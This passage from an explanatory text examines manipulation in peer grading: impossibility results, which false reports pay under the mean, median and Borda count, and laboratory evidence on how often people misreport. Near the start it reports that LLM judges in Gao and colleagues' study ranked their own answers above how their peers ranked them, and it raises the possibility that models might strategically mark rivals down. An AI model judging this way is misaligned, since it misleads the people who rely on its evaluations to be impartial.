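There is no evidence that the models did this. Nobody had told them to compete, and the main ranking used answers without names, although a model might recognise another's style. Models with higher scores tended to give lower ones (the correlation was −0.69), but the ban on self-grades would produce a negative correlation even if all twelve judges were honest and equally strict. This is because the best model doesn't grade its own answers, so the answers it grades are weaker on average than those the other models grade. Correcting for strictness moved no model by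 more than two places.

In Gao, Liu and colleagues' *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2026), six models ranked one another's answers and their own. The researchers combined the rankings with the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the submitted rankings. That order is therefore also the most probable one under the Mallows model. Most models ranked themselves higher than their peers ranked them. On a set of general questions, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average rank of 3.0, while its peers gave it 3.9.

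Leaving out the self-rankings changed the models' average places in the combined rankings by at most about a third of a place on the three question sets that Gao and colleagues wrote with GPT-4. They conclude that combining rankings greatly reduces the effect of self-preference. But on the mathematics questions, a third of a place was enough to decide the winner, which was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o with self-rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without them. The researchers leave strategic behaviour for future work, so their results concern models that favour themselves but do not deliberately mark down a rival.

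Banning self-grades can also violate unanimity, in the sense that if everybody scores one person's work above another's, it should get the higher final grade. The earlier example of the woman and the man who both think her work is better had this problem under the mean. With two people, no other sensible rule that ignores self-grades can solve it. Write W(x) for the woman's final grade when the man gives her x, and M(x) for his final grade when she gives him x. In the original example, he gives her 7 and she gives him 8, so unanimity requires

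W(7) > M(8)

Now reverse the roles. Both think his work is better, but he marks more generously. He gives himself 9 and her 8, while she gives him 7 and herself 6. Unanimity then requires

M(7) > W(8)

If a higher score never lowers the grade of the person who receives it, these requirements combine into

W(8) ≥ W(7) > M(8) ≥ M(7) > W(8)

which is impossible, because W(8) cannot be greater than itself. The rule cannot tell the two situations apart without the self-grades, since they contain the only evidence of how generously each person marks.

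Larger groups have the same problem. Olckers and Walsh report that in 2003 Yew-Kwang Ng and Guang-Zhen Sun found a conflict between respecting unanimity and excluding self-grades. In 2012 Shinji Ohseto strengthened the result, proving that with a large enough finite set of possible grades, no rule can exclude self-grades, respect unanimity and ensure that higher scores never hurt. The conflict arises because people use the scale differently, so even honest reviewers can produce a result they all disagree with.

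An impartial rule can use self-grades, as long as no one's self-grade affects their own result. With two people, a rule could score each person by taking the grade they receive from the other and subtracting the other's self-grade. In the original example, the woman gets 7 − 6 = 1 and the man gets 8 − 9 = −1, so her work comes first, as both think it should.

### The same rules under different motives

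The table below applies when nobody judges their own work or earns credit for reviewing. If the number of scores is even, the median is the lower of the two middle scores.

| What the reviewer wants | Mean | Median | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final grades close to their own opinion | Manipulable | Strategyproof | Produces no grades |
| A prize for the work they think is best | Manipulable | Manipulable | Manipulable |
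| A high grade or points total for their own work | Strategyproof | Strategyproof | Strategyproof |
| A high rank or a prize for their own work | Manipulable | Manipulable | Manipulable |
| A low grade or points total for a particular rival | Manipulable | Manipulable | Manipulable |

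## When a false report pays

Student B thinks A's work deserves a 9 and is the best of the three submissions B read. Under the mean, the median or the Borda count, B can win the prize for best work by giving A's work a 0 or, if the teacher asks for rankings, by putting it last behind D's and E's.

| Rule | A's result if B is honest | A's result if B lies | B's own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.00 | 5.00 | 7.67 |
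| Median | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Borda count | 5 | 3 | 5 |

B's own result never changes. Under the mean B overtakes A, and under the other two rules B turns a tie into a win.

A much smaller lie would have been enough, such as the 7 in the earlier examples or, under the Borda count, ranking A second behind D. But B can choose such a small lie only if B knows roughly how the others reported. Without that knowledge, a 0 is the surest choice, but it is also the easiest for a teacher to notice.

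If B doesn't care about the prize and only wants A's grade to be close to 9, B can report 10 under the mean and raise the grade from 8 to 8.33. Under the median, which is strategyproof in grading, no false report can bring the grade closer to 9.

LeGrand and Cytron, in *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, give the best report under the mean for a reviewer with this motive:

best report = n × (grade the reviewer wants) − (sum of the other scores)

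If the answer is off the scale, the reviewer reports the nearest end. For B, the answer is 3 × 9 − 15 = 12, so B reports 10. LeGrand and Cytron's example uses five critics' ratings of the film *Videodrome* on a scale from 0 to 1. The most enthusiastic critic gave it 0.88 and could have raised the average from 0.716 to 0.74 by giving it 1.

To use the formula, a reviewer must know or guess the sum of the other scores, and a wrong guess can backfire. Student A's earlier lie, a 9 that brought C's grade to exactly 7, works only because D and E both gave C's work a 6. If they had given it 8s, the same lie would have made the grade 8.33, which is further from 7 than the 7.67 that an honest score would have produced. A reviewer who just wants a rival's grade to be low doesn't take this risk, since a lower score never raises a mean or a median.

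### How far one report can move a result

Under the mean, a reviewer who reports r′ instead of r changes the grade by

(r′ − r) / n

where n is the number of reviewers. B's honest score is 9, so B can take at most 3 points off A's grade with three reviewers and 0.9 with ten.

Under the median with an odd number of reviewers, a reviewer can lower the result by at most the gap between the median and the next score below it. For A's work that gap is one point, from 8 to 7. A reviewer whose honest score is already below the median can't lower it at all, so D, who gave A the 7, can't reduce A's grade.

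A false report can sometimes move the median more than the mean. If a submission's scores are 9, 9 and 2, and one of the reviewers who gave a 9 switches to 0, the mean falls from 6.67 to 3.67 but the median falls from 9 to 2. The median protects a submission well only when the other reviewers roughly agree, because moving one score from above the median to below it shifts the median to the next score down. With nine scores spread at random over a ten-point scale, that gap averages one point, and a reviewer with an honest score of 9 could lower the mean by the same amount by reporting 0. If the nine scores all fall within a three-point range, the typical gap is only 0.3.

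Under the Borda count, a reviewer of k submissions can lower a rival's total by at most k − 1 points, by moving it from first place to last. That is 1/k of the points the rival could earn from k reviewers, so one Borda ranking influences a submission's total about as much as one score influences a mean. But the points a reviewer takes from one submission must go to others, as A's two lost points go to D and E.

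### Who has something to gain

A lower grade for student A helps student B only if there is a prize or a curve, and students seem to understand this. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a survey in which respondents expected classmates to grade aggressively to improve their own class rank.

A reviewer must also have read the work of someone they could overtake. The table shows the best place each of the five students can reach by lying, if everyone else is honest.

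| Student | Mean: honest → best | Median: honest → best | Borda count: honest → best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st → 1st | Joint 1st → joint 1st | Joint 1st → joint 1st |
| B | 2nd → 1st | Joint 1st → 1st | Joint 1st → 1st |
| C | 3rd → 1st | 3rd → 3rd | 3rd → joint 2nd |
| D | 4th → 3rd | 4th → 4th | 4th → 4th |
| E | 5th → 4th | 5th → 5th | 5th → 5th |

C can take the prize with an average of only 6.33, well behind the leaders, because C read both of their papers. If C gives each a 0, both averages fall to 5.33. Under the median, the same two zeros leave B on 8 and A on 7, still ahead of C's 6. The Borda count also stops C, because C can't rank both A and B last. The best C can do is rank A last, which brings A down to C's total of 3 points but leaves B ahead.

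A, by contrast, would gain from marking B down under the median and the Borda count, where the two are tied, but cannot because A never read B's work.

In a large class most reviewers are in A's position. If 1,000 students each read five randomly chosen submissions, the chance that a student reads any particular rival's work is about 0.5%. Under these three rules, a student's report affects only the results of the submissions they read, so a false report can raise them by at most five places. Five places out of 1,000 rarely matter unless the student is just below a cut-off. The risk is greater in small classes and in specialised fields where the organiser matches reviewers to work like their own.

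### Scores need no strategy, but rankings do

Giving everybody the lowest score is a dominant strategy for a competitive reviewer when the organiser ranks submissions by their mean scores (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020, *Catch Me if I Can*). B and E can both do this without knowing whether their own work is near the top or the bottom. The strategy is less attractive under rules such as CrowdGrader's, which may give less weight to a reviewer whose scores are far from everyone else's.

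No equally simple plan exists for rankings. Stelmakh and colleagues studied a case the same size as the five-student example, in which five people each rank three submissions under the Borda count. They assumed that the organiser assigns submissions at random, all reviewers can see the true order, and only one of them lies. They tried every fixed reordering of the three submissions, such as always swapping the top two. None did better than honesty for every position of the liar's own work.

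Reversing the ranking, for example, helps a student near the top of the class, because it puts the strongest rivals last. It doesn't help a student near the bottom and can hurt them. E's honest ranking is B, C, D, so D, the rival just above E, already gets no points from E, but would get two if E reversed the order.

Which false report helps a grader therefore depends on where the grader's own work ranks. Stelmakh and colleagues asked students to manipulate a ranking game, collected their strategies, and calculated how much each strategy would gain on average against honest opponents. The game had 20 players, with values from 1 to 20, who each ranked four others. The table shows how a player with value 10 would rank players with values 16, 12, 7 and 2.

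| Strategy | Ranking submitted | Average effect on the liar's place |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 16, 12, 7, 2 | – |
| Reverse the order | 2, 7, 12, 16 | Helps some players and hurts others, with no net gain |
| Put better players at the bottom, closest last | 2, 7, 16, 12 | Hurts some players, but is a gain overall |
| Put worse players at the bottom | 12, 16, 7, 2 | Never helps |
| Put the most distant player first and the closest last | 2, 16, 7, 12 | Helps at every place |

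The last strategy works because only nearby players are likely to swap places with the liar. A player worth 10 can safely give points to the player worth 16, who will almost certainly finish ahead. A rougher strategy, in which players reverse the ranking if they are in the top half and are honest otherwise, also helped at every place. So a liar doesn't need to know their exact place, but a student who wrongly believes they are near the top may lose by reversing.

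The same logic applied to a trial of peer grading at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In 2013 the NSF planned to have applicants in groups of 25 to 40 rank seven of one another's grant proposals, and to combine the rankings with a Borda count. In *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) argue that an applicant cares most about standing out from the closest competitors. The applicant with the fifth-best of 25 proposals, near the edge of being funded, gains by lowering the fourth-best and giving the points to one of the worst. Reversing the whole ranking is a crude way to do this, and Naghizadeh and Liu expect it to benefit applicants with relatively strong proposals. The NSF had described mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with incentives, as the theoretical basis of its scheme, but *Impartial Peer Review* (Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues, 2015) objects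 that the scheme offers no theoretical guarantees and is open to manipulation. The scheme did include a bonus for reviewers who agreed with the others, and reversing a ranking put that bonus at risk.

### The Borda count when reviewers are uncertain

An example in which B gains by lying proves that a rule is manipulable, but B can rarely be sure of being in that situation. In *Peer reviewing and manipulation under uncertainty*, Carver and Turrini ask whether a person who doesn't know who is reviewing what gains on average by lying. In their model, n people each submit a proposal and rank m others, and the k proposals with the most Borda points win. Everyone agrees on the true order of quality, only one person considers lying, and ties go to the better proposal.

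For a given false ranking, they count the possible assignments in which it turns the liar from a loser into a winner, subtract those in which it does the reverse, and divide by the number of assignments:

expected gain = (assignments where lying wins a place − assignments where lying loses one) / all possible assignments

If everyone ranks everyone else, no one gains by lying in this model. When all reports are honest, the proposal in place r gets (n − r)(n − 2) points, so neighbours in the final order are n − 2 points apart. A reviewer who moves a proposal from first to last takes n − 2 points from it. The reviewer whose proposal is second can therefore tie with the leader but not overtake it. Everyone else cannot even tie with the proposal just above their own, because they honestly rank it below first and so have fewer points to withhold. Even if ties could go either way, the lie would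 matter only when there is a single winner.

With fewer reviews each, the gaps between neighbours shrink and depend on luck. Carver and Turrini had a computer check every assignment and every false ranking for groups of up to six, and some cases with seven. These are the results for six people, by number of winners:

| Proposals each person ranks | A lie pays on average, even for someone who doesn't know their place | A lie pays only for someone who knows their place | A lie pays only for someone who knows the assignment | No lie ever pays |
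|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–2 winners | 3 winners | 4 winners | 5 winners |
| 3 | 1–4 winners | – | – | 5 winners |
| 4 | 1–3 winners | – | – | 4–5 winners |
| 5 | – | – | – | Any number |

Lying is most attractive when there are few winners. When each person ranks four proposals and two win, the person with the third-best proposal can raise their chance of winning by 21.5 percentage points. Every lie that achieves this puts the second-best of the four, usually the one just ahead of the liar's own, in last place, and the order of the other three makes no difference. Nobody else in the group can gain by lying, but no lie hurts the person who tells it, so someone who doesn't know where they stand loses nothing by trying.

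With four winners instead of two, lying can hurt the liar. The person in fourth place can now lose 21.5 percentage points by lying, and the worst lies rank the third-best of the four proposals first. That proposal is usually just behind the liar's own and overtakes it as a result. When few people win, a liar can take points from a strong rival and give them to proposals with no chance. When most people win, the liars with something at stake are near the bottom, and any points they give away may go to someone who can displace them.

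These results give an organiser only limited reassurance. Prizes and grants usually have few winners, and in that case lying helped the liar in every group of six except the one in which everyone ranked everyone. Real reviewers also disagree about quality, so the gap of n − 2 points may not exist. In the five-student example, A and B tie even when everyone is honest.

Carver and Turrini suggest dividing large populations into small groups that are known to be safe. That could make the grading less accurate, as it did in the closed groups that Caragiannis and colleagues simulated.

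### Why dropping extreme scores does not stop exaggeration

B's 0 can lower A's grade even under a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores. If the 0 is the lowest score A receives, the rule drops it but keeps another low score that it would otherwise have dropped.

The earlier scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2 have a trimmed mean of 7.67. If the reviewer who gave the 9 reports 0 instead, the rule drops the 0 and one of the 8s, and the remaining 8, 7 and 2 average 5.67. The false report lowers the trimmed mean by 2 points, but it would lower an ordinary mean by 1.8, so trimming slightly increases the damage in this case.

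One formula covers the mean, the trimmed mean and the median. Let r be the reviewer's honest score, h the highest score the rule keeps, and l the highest of the low scores it drops, or 0 if it drops none. As long as r is above l, the most the reviewer can take off the grade is

(min(r, h) − l) / (number of scores kept)

In the example, this is (8 − 2) / 3 = 2. Trimming shrinks the numerator, especially when reviewers agree, but it also shrinks the denominator because each remaining score counts for more.

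Exaggeration also spreads when every reviewer reports strategically. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, study reviewers who each want the mean to be close to their own target. In a Nash equilibrium, no reviewer can get a better result by changing only their own report. If all the targets differ, at most one reviewer in any such equilibrium reports a grade between the extremes of the scale, and that reviewer gets exactly the grade they want. The earlier game over A's grade, which ended at the 7 that D wanted, fits this pattern. Li and colleagues obtain a similar result for reviewers who know only how likely different targets are. Reviewers who can see one another's current reports can also reach an equilibrium by taking turns adjusting their own.

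*Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) shows that trimming leaves this incentive in place. Nash equilibrium predicts very little here. If all five reviewers report a 3, for instance, none of them can change a trimmed mean alone, even if they all want an 8. The paper therefore uses strong equilibria, in which no group of reviewers could all do better by changing their reports together. In these equilibria, unless the rule keeps only the median, every reviewer who wants a higher final grade reports the top of the scale, and every reviewer who wants a lower one reports the bottom.

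In one of their examples, rescaled to ten points, five reviewers want grades of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5:

| Rule | Grade from honest reports | Reports in equilibrium | Grade in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.9 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 4.0 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 3.5 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 3.33 |
| Median | 2.5 | 0, 0, 2.5, 10, 10 (one of several) | 2.5 |

The reviewer who wants a grade of 2.5 shows why nobody moderates their report under the trimmed mean. The other reports are 0, 0, 10 and 10, so an honest 2.5 would count in full and produce a grade of 4.17. Reporting 0 lowers the grade to 3.33, which is closer to 2.5.

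The equilibrium grades are the ones that honest reviewers would get under one of Moulin's phantom rules. With t scores dropped at each end, the n − 1 phantoms are at

10 × (j − t) / (n − 2t), for j = 1, …, n − 1

with any value below 0 or above 10 moved to the end of the scale. For five reviewers this puts them at 2, 4, 6 and 8 under the mean, and at 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10 when the rule drops one score at each end. More trimming moves the phantoms outwards, so the equilibrium grade gets closer to what the median reviewer wants and can end up further from the middle of the scale. This is awkward for an organiser who adopted trimming to avoid extreme grades. In the published version, Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023), in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, add that trimming makes reviewers happier on average but leaves the least satisfied one worse off.

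Their laboratory experiment broadly supported the theory, since most reports were at the extremes with or without trimming, though less so when the median was used. Evidence from professional judges is more favourable to trimming. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, found that judges of halfpipe skiing favoured athletes from their own country until the sport began dropping the highest and lowest scores, after which the bias was mostly insignificant. They suggest that judges care about their reputation, and the published results mark every dropped score. Anonymous student reviewers have no reputation to protect, so the skiing result may not apply in a classroom.

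### Raising one's own grade under PeerRank

Under the mean, the median and the Borda count, a false report can change only other people's results. Under Walsh's PeerRank, students can also raise their own grades, because the rule weights each reviewer's scores by the grade of that reviewer's own work. The five-student example shows how a student could exploit this.

A's work received a 9 from B, an 8 from C and a 7 from D. A also reviews D, and can make D's 7 count for less by giving D's work a 0 instead of an honest 5. The PeerRank grades are then:

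| Student | A honest | A gives D a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.16 | 8.31 |
| B | 7.55 | 7.46 |
| C | 6.51 | 6.59 |
| D | 4.60 | 2.43 |
| E | 3.29 | 3.29 |

D loses more than two points and falls to last place. A's grade rises by 0.15 because D's harsh score now has about half as much weight. If A also gives C a 0, A's grade rises to 8.42, because C's 8 is below B's 9 as well. A's grade can't exceed 9, because a weighted average can't be higher than its highest score.

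B can also gain by inflating grades. B received 8s from D and E and a 7 from C, whose work B did not review. B can't reduce C's weight directly, but giving D and E full marks makes their 8s count for more, which raises B's grade from 7.55 to 7.66. It also lowers A's grade, partly because D, who gave A a 7, now has more influence.

These gains are small, but they could tempt even a student who cares only about their own absolute grade. To benefit, the student must know or guess which of the people they review marked them harshly. If Walsh's optional bonus for accurate reviewing were added at the equal weighting Walsh uses, A's lie about D would lower A's grade in this example, because A would lose far more of the bonus by giving D's work a 0 than A would gain through the weights.

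## Whether reviewers misreport in practice

Many reviewers misreport when they can gain from it, but few do so as fully as theory predicts. Misreporting is hard to measure because scores alone don't show what reviewers honestly thought. Student D's honest 7 for A's work looks the same as the dishonest 7 that student B could give to win the prize. Experimenters therefore hire independent judges for comparison, vary what reviewers stand to gain, or tell participants what their opinions are supposed to be.

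### Counting other people's envelopes

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, gave 160 students, working in groups of eight, half an hour to complete form letters and put them in hand-addressed envelopes. Each student then counted the envelopes in everyone else's box and rated the quality of one envelope from each on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. They also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, to count and rate all the envelopes.

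Students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In half the sessions, the most productive student in each group also won a $25 bonus. Sometimes the experimenter's assessment alone decided who won, and sometimes the average of the experimenter's and the seven classmates' assessments did. The table shows the average output per student.

| | No bonus | Bonus, experimenter decides | Bonus, classmates' reports count |
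|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Quality-adjusted output, according to the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Quality-adjusted output, according to classmates | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| Classmates' figure minus the letter carrier's | +0.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

When their reports could decide the bonus, students credited their classmates with two fewer envelopes (about 21%) than the letter carrier did. Without a bonus, their counts were, if anything, slightly higher than the carrier's.

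Students lied more readily about the quality of a classmate's work, which is a matter of opinion, than about the number of envelopes, which anyone could check. When a classmate had completed as many envelopes as they had, they did not systematically undercount, but they rated the quality about 0.19 lower than the letter carrier did. They undercounted mainly when a classmate had completed more than they had, and reported a lead of four envelopes as about three. They therefore targeted the rivals most likely to beat them, as theory predicts, but understated their rivals' work less than they could have. The best strategy was to report zero for everybody, yet only 9 of roughly 280 reports put a classmate's output at zero.

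Some of the harshness had no strategic purpose. When the experimenter alone decided the bonus, students gained nothing by marking classmates down, but their assessments were still one envelope too low. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that this was an emotional response to competition, and estimate that it explains 47% of the downgrading in the sessions where reports did count. The estimate is shaky because the one-envelope gap was only marginally significant and the calculation assumes that the effects of emotion and strategy add up. If it is roughly right, a rule that removed every gain from lying would still leave some reviewers too harsh.

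The students also worked less when classmates' reports counted, completing 2.5 fewer envelopes than when the experimenter decided, and fewer even than students who had no bonus to work for. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010), the article based on this work, concludes that competition increases effort only when people can't undermine one another.

Fear of unfair reports may explain the drop in quality-adjusted output. Only 60% of the students whose classmates' reports counted expected those reports to be accurate, and differences in this expectation accounted for the whole drop. The researchers asked about it after the work was over, so doing badly may have made some students more pessimistic about the reports.

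Students in ordinary courses have similar fears. In the survey that Chakraborty and colleagues describe, 49% of 549 students expected classmates to mark down their rivals. This measures distrust, not how many students actually do it. But if a teacher announces peer grading on a curve, that distrust could reduce students' effort somewhat, even if everyone then grades honestly.

### Art for a shared prize

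Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, studied peer review among people competing to exhibit their art. One of the researchers describes the design in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, published in The Conversation. In each round, 144 participants drew images on a computer, submitted them to an exhibition of their choice, and scored three other people's images from 0 to 10. Artists and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Images with high scores went on display and earned money for the artist.

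The researchers varied how they paid for displayed images. In one condition, each displayed image earned a fixed amount, so reviewers had little reason to want others to fail. In the competitive condition, the artists whose images were displayed shared the reward. Four successful artists would get a quarter each, but if one of them, as a reviewer, kept another out with a low score, the remaining three would get a third each. That reviewer would gain even though the score of their own image hadn't changed.

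Reviewers responded to this incentive. A consistent number of them gave lower scores to artists who had chosen the same exhibition as they had, and reviewers agreed with one another less. Participants chose their own exhibitions, so competing images might have differed from the rest in other ways that explain the lower scores. The comparison with the fixed-reward condition makes this less likely, because participants could choose exhibitions there too.

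To find out how the low scores affected the selection, the researchers had 620 people from outside the experiment rate the images. Reviewers rejected many more good images with competition and accepted more poor ones without it, so removing the competition did not make the reviews accurate. Competition also made the images more varied and innovative, although it did not raise their average creativity. A teacher or conference that drops its prizes to get fairer reviews might therefore get less varied and innovative work.

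### Promotions and business funding

Misreporting also occurs outside the laboratory, where more is at stake. Olckers and Walsh cite a 2019 study by Huang and colleagues of 432 employees who graded their coworkers. Employees gave lower grades to coworkers they were competing with for promotion.

In Huang and colleagues' model, as Stelmakh and colleagues describe it, a strategic employee lowers the grades of strong coworkers and raises those of weak ones. The average grade the employee gives can then stay the same, so an organiser who looks only for unusually low averages would miss the manipulation. In the five-student example, B could give A a 7 instead of a 9 and E a 5 instead of a 3. The grades B gives would still average 5.33, but B would win the prize.

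In a 2022 study, Hussam and colleagues asked 1,345 entrepreneurs to assess one another. Their reports became less accurate when funding depended on the reports. According to Olckers and Walsh, the entrepreneurs favoured their friends and family, which an impartial rule would not prevent.

### Learning to manipulate a ranking

Rankings are harder to manipulate than scores, and Olckers and Walsh suggest that this complexity may discourage manipulation. But in Stelmakh and colleagues' ranking game, people quickly learned how to do it.

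Fifty-five students from a graduate course on artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University played five rounds under the Borda count. The researchers told them to manipulate because many students would probably be honest in a real class for ethical reasons. In the first four rounds, the other players were computer programs that always ranked honestly. After each of those rounds, the students learned whether their ranking had been better for them than a random one, and after the second they also received a hint about how the game worked.

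The researchers identified the students' strategies from their rankings and written explanations. The percentages below leave out the students whose strategy was unclear.

| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order | 50% | 33% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Put the most distant player first and the closest last | 37% | 53% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Reverse the order only if in the top half | 9% | 8% | 2% | 1% | – |
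| Put better players at the bottom | 2% | 4% | – | – | – |
| Put worse players at the bottom | 2% | 2% | – | – | – |
| Counter the "closest last" strategy | – | – | – | – | 16% |
| Number of students with an unclear strategy | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

Half of the students began by reversing the order, which gains nothing on average. By the third round, nearly all of them had found a strategy that helps at every place in the ranking. Complexity was therefore an obstacle for only two rounds, but these were graduate students with a hint and regular feedback. Students in an ordinary course may get a grade only a few times a term and never learn whether a false ranking helped them, so the first round is probably a better guide to how they would behave.

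In the fifth round the students played against one another, and about a third of them had no clear strategy. Most of the others still put their closest rivals last. If everybody does this, players with very high or very low values benefit because they are far from most other players. The 16% who anticipated this saw their rivals as the players who were about as far from the nearer end of the scale as they were, whichever end that was.

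The experiment measures whether people can work out how to cheat, not how often they choose to. Participants had no real work to defend, and the instructions removed any moral objection to cheating.

### A statistical test for manipulation

Stelmakh and colleagues used these rankings to try out a test that a teacher could run on a class. It relies on the fact that honest reviewers ignore their own work when they rank other people's, whereas manipulators take it into account. The test works as follows:

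1. For each reviewer, find the final place of the reviewer's own work.
2. Subtract the average place it would have had if that reviewer had submitted a random ranking. A negative result means that the actual ranking helped the reviewer.
3. Add up the results for all reviewers.
4. Randomly reassign the works to different authors, without making anyone the author of something they reviewed, and calculate the total again. Repeat this many times.
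5. Conclude that there was manipulation if the real total is lower than about 95% of the totals from reassigned authors.

Written as a formula, the total is

τ = Σᵢ (place of i's work under i's actual ranking − average place of i's work under a random ranking by i)

Under the Borda count, student B ties with A for first place if B ranks honestly, which we can count as place 1.5. Of the six rankings B could submit, the two that put A first produce this tie and the other four make B the sole winner, so a random ranking gives B an average place of 1.17. B's honest ranking therefore adds 1.5 − 1.17 = +0.33 to the total. If B puts A last instead, B wins outright and adds 1 − 1.17 = −0.17.

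A single negative number doesn't show manipulation, since an honest ranking can also happen to help the person who submits it. The test therefore compares the real total with totals calculated after randomly reassigning authors. If all reviewers ignored their own work when ranking, the real authors should benefit no more from the rankings than randomly chosen ones. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that the test then raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the aggregation rule. A teacher can use it to detect that a class contains manipulators, but not to identify them.

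The test works much better if the teacher also has honest rankings to compare with, such as the teacher's own. It can then measure how much each reviewer's ranking would help if everyone else were honest, which is the situation most manipulators seem to plan for. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 20 from the 55 students and recorded how often the test detected them:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
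|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With honest rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The test is nearly useless here without honest rankings. In the second and fourth rounds it detected manipulation less often than the 5% allowed for false alarms, although nearly every student was manipulating. When so many people lie, a strategy designed to beat honest players may no longer help the players who use it, and the test detects only rankings that help. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the failure in the fifth round to an unlucky assignment of players to reviewers that made manipulation hard to detect.

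The test has limited use because it requires honest rankings. A teacher who has already ranked every submission hardly needs the students' rankings, except as an exercise or to learn whether relying on them next year would be safe.

### Honesty under the mean and the median

A strategyproof rule removes the reward for lying, but people may still lie. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested this with 120 participants at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, who voted in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. The researchers gave each participant an ideal division and paid them more the closer the result came to it. Half the groups used the mean of the five proposals and the other half the median for each project.

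Three medians need not add up to 100, so the researchers scaled them up or down until they did. This makes the rule slightly manipulable. In one case the honest medians were 10, 10 and 60, which scaling turned into 12.5, 12.5 and 75. A participant who wanted 20, 20 and 60 could have got that result by proposing 35, 35 and 30, because the medians would then have been 10, 10 and 30, and scaling would have doubled them. None of the participants who could have gained from such a misreport found it.

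Participants soon learned to exaggerate under the mean. When they did not know what the others wanted, 21% of their proposals were honest in the first round, but only 2% in the fifth. Over the whole experiment, 6% of proposals were honest under the mean and 19% under the median. The difference is in the expected direction, but 19% is very low for a rule under which most participants had nothing to gain by lying.

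Most of them had nothing to lose by misreporting either. When the result is the median of five proposals, one person can propose almost anything on the same side of the median without changing it. About 60% of proposals under the median rule were as good for the participant as any other, assuming the rest of the group was honest. When participants knew what everyone wanted, 42% of those in the decisive position were honest, compared with 19% of the others. Some participants said they had misreported to irritate the rest of the group.

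Participants still earned more under the median, averaging 39.3 points per round compared with 33.3 under the mean, even though Puppe and Rollmann had chosen the ideal divisions so that perfectly strategic groups would reach the same result under both. Proposals under the median were also closer to what participants really wanted.

A teacher who uses a strategyproof rule may therefore still get dishonest scores. Several false scores together can change the result even when one alone would not. Students may be more honest if they understand that they cannot gain by exaggerating under the median, but the experiment did not test this.

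### How often people manipulate the Borda count

Borda reports are easy to manipulate in theory. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, made manipulation easier still by giving one voter information that the others lacked. Their 144 participants voted in committees of three on four options, P, Q, R and S, with 4 points for a first place and 1 for a last. The researchers again assigned everyone's preferences by paying participants different amounts depending on which option won.

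| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed voter's honest points | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second voter's honest points | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Third voter's honest points | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Total if everyone is honest | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Total if the informed voter reports P, S, R, Q | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Total if the informed voter reports Q, P, R, S | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

If everyone reports honestly, the winner is Q, the informed voter's second choice. The informed voter can make P win instead by putting Q last, and would earn €1.50 more. But P would then be only one point ahead of Q and R. If another voter does something unexpected, R may win, and the informed voter would earn €1.80 less than if Q had won.

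When the informed voters knew the others' preferences but not their votes, they attempted the manipulation in only 10 of 72 cases (14%). When they also knew the votes, and so ran no risk, they attempted it in about half of the cases where a manipulation was possible. Whether P or Q paid all three voters equally made no significant difference. Uncertainty seems to have deterred people more than concern for fairness did.

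Many of the other informed voters also misreported, but to protect themselves against a worse result. In 47% of cases where they knew only the preferences, they put Q first, ahead of their real favourite, which made this acceptable option almost certain to win. Kube and Puppe call this "satisficing", or settling for something good enough. Only 31% of informed votes were honest, even though the rate of successful manipulation was low.

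Uninformed voters were honest about 75% of the time, although they had no evident reason to lie. Kube and Puppe ran a further experiment with 96 people, none of whom had extra information, to check whether these voters were trying to thwart an informed opponent. Voters in the two uninformed roles were honest about as often, 73% of the time. Kube and Puppe suspect that people who have come to a laboratory to make decisions find it hard to simply report what is on the sheet in front of them. If so, the laboratory setting may also explain part of the dishonesty in other voting experiments.

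Kube and Puppe regard the 50% rate as an upper limit for real elections, which are more complicated. That seems too confident, because their participants voted only three times, learned the results only at the end, and could gain €1.50. The students in Stelmakh and colleagues' game became far better at manipulating once they had feedback.

### Voters who are not candidates

The participants in the last two experiments voted on budgets and abstract options. They resemble reviewers who care about the outcome but have no work of their own in the competition, such as a student who wants each grade to match their own opinion. A teacher therefore can't use those experiments to estimate how often student B would mark A down to win a prize.

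Being a candidate could make misreporting either more or less common. A candidate has a more personal reason to lie, and the emotional response that Carpenter and colleagues suspect might make it worse. On the other hand, a false report in peer grading harms someone who did the work, whereas a false report about an assigned preference for option Q misrepresents nothing the voter believes. The studies also differ in how the researchers could recognise a false report:

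| Study | Were the reviewers candidates? | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
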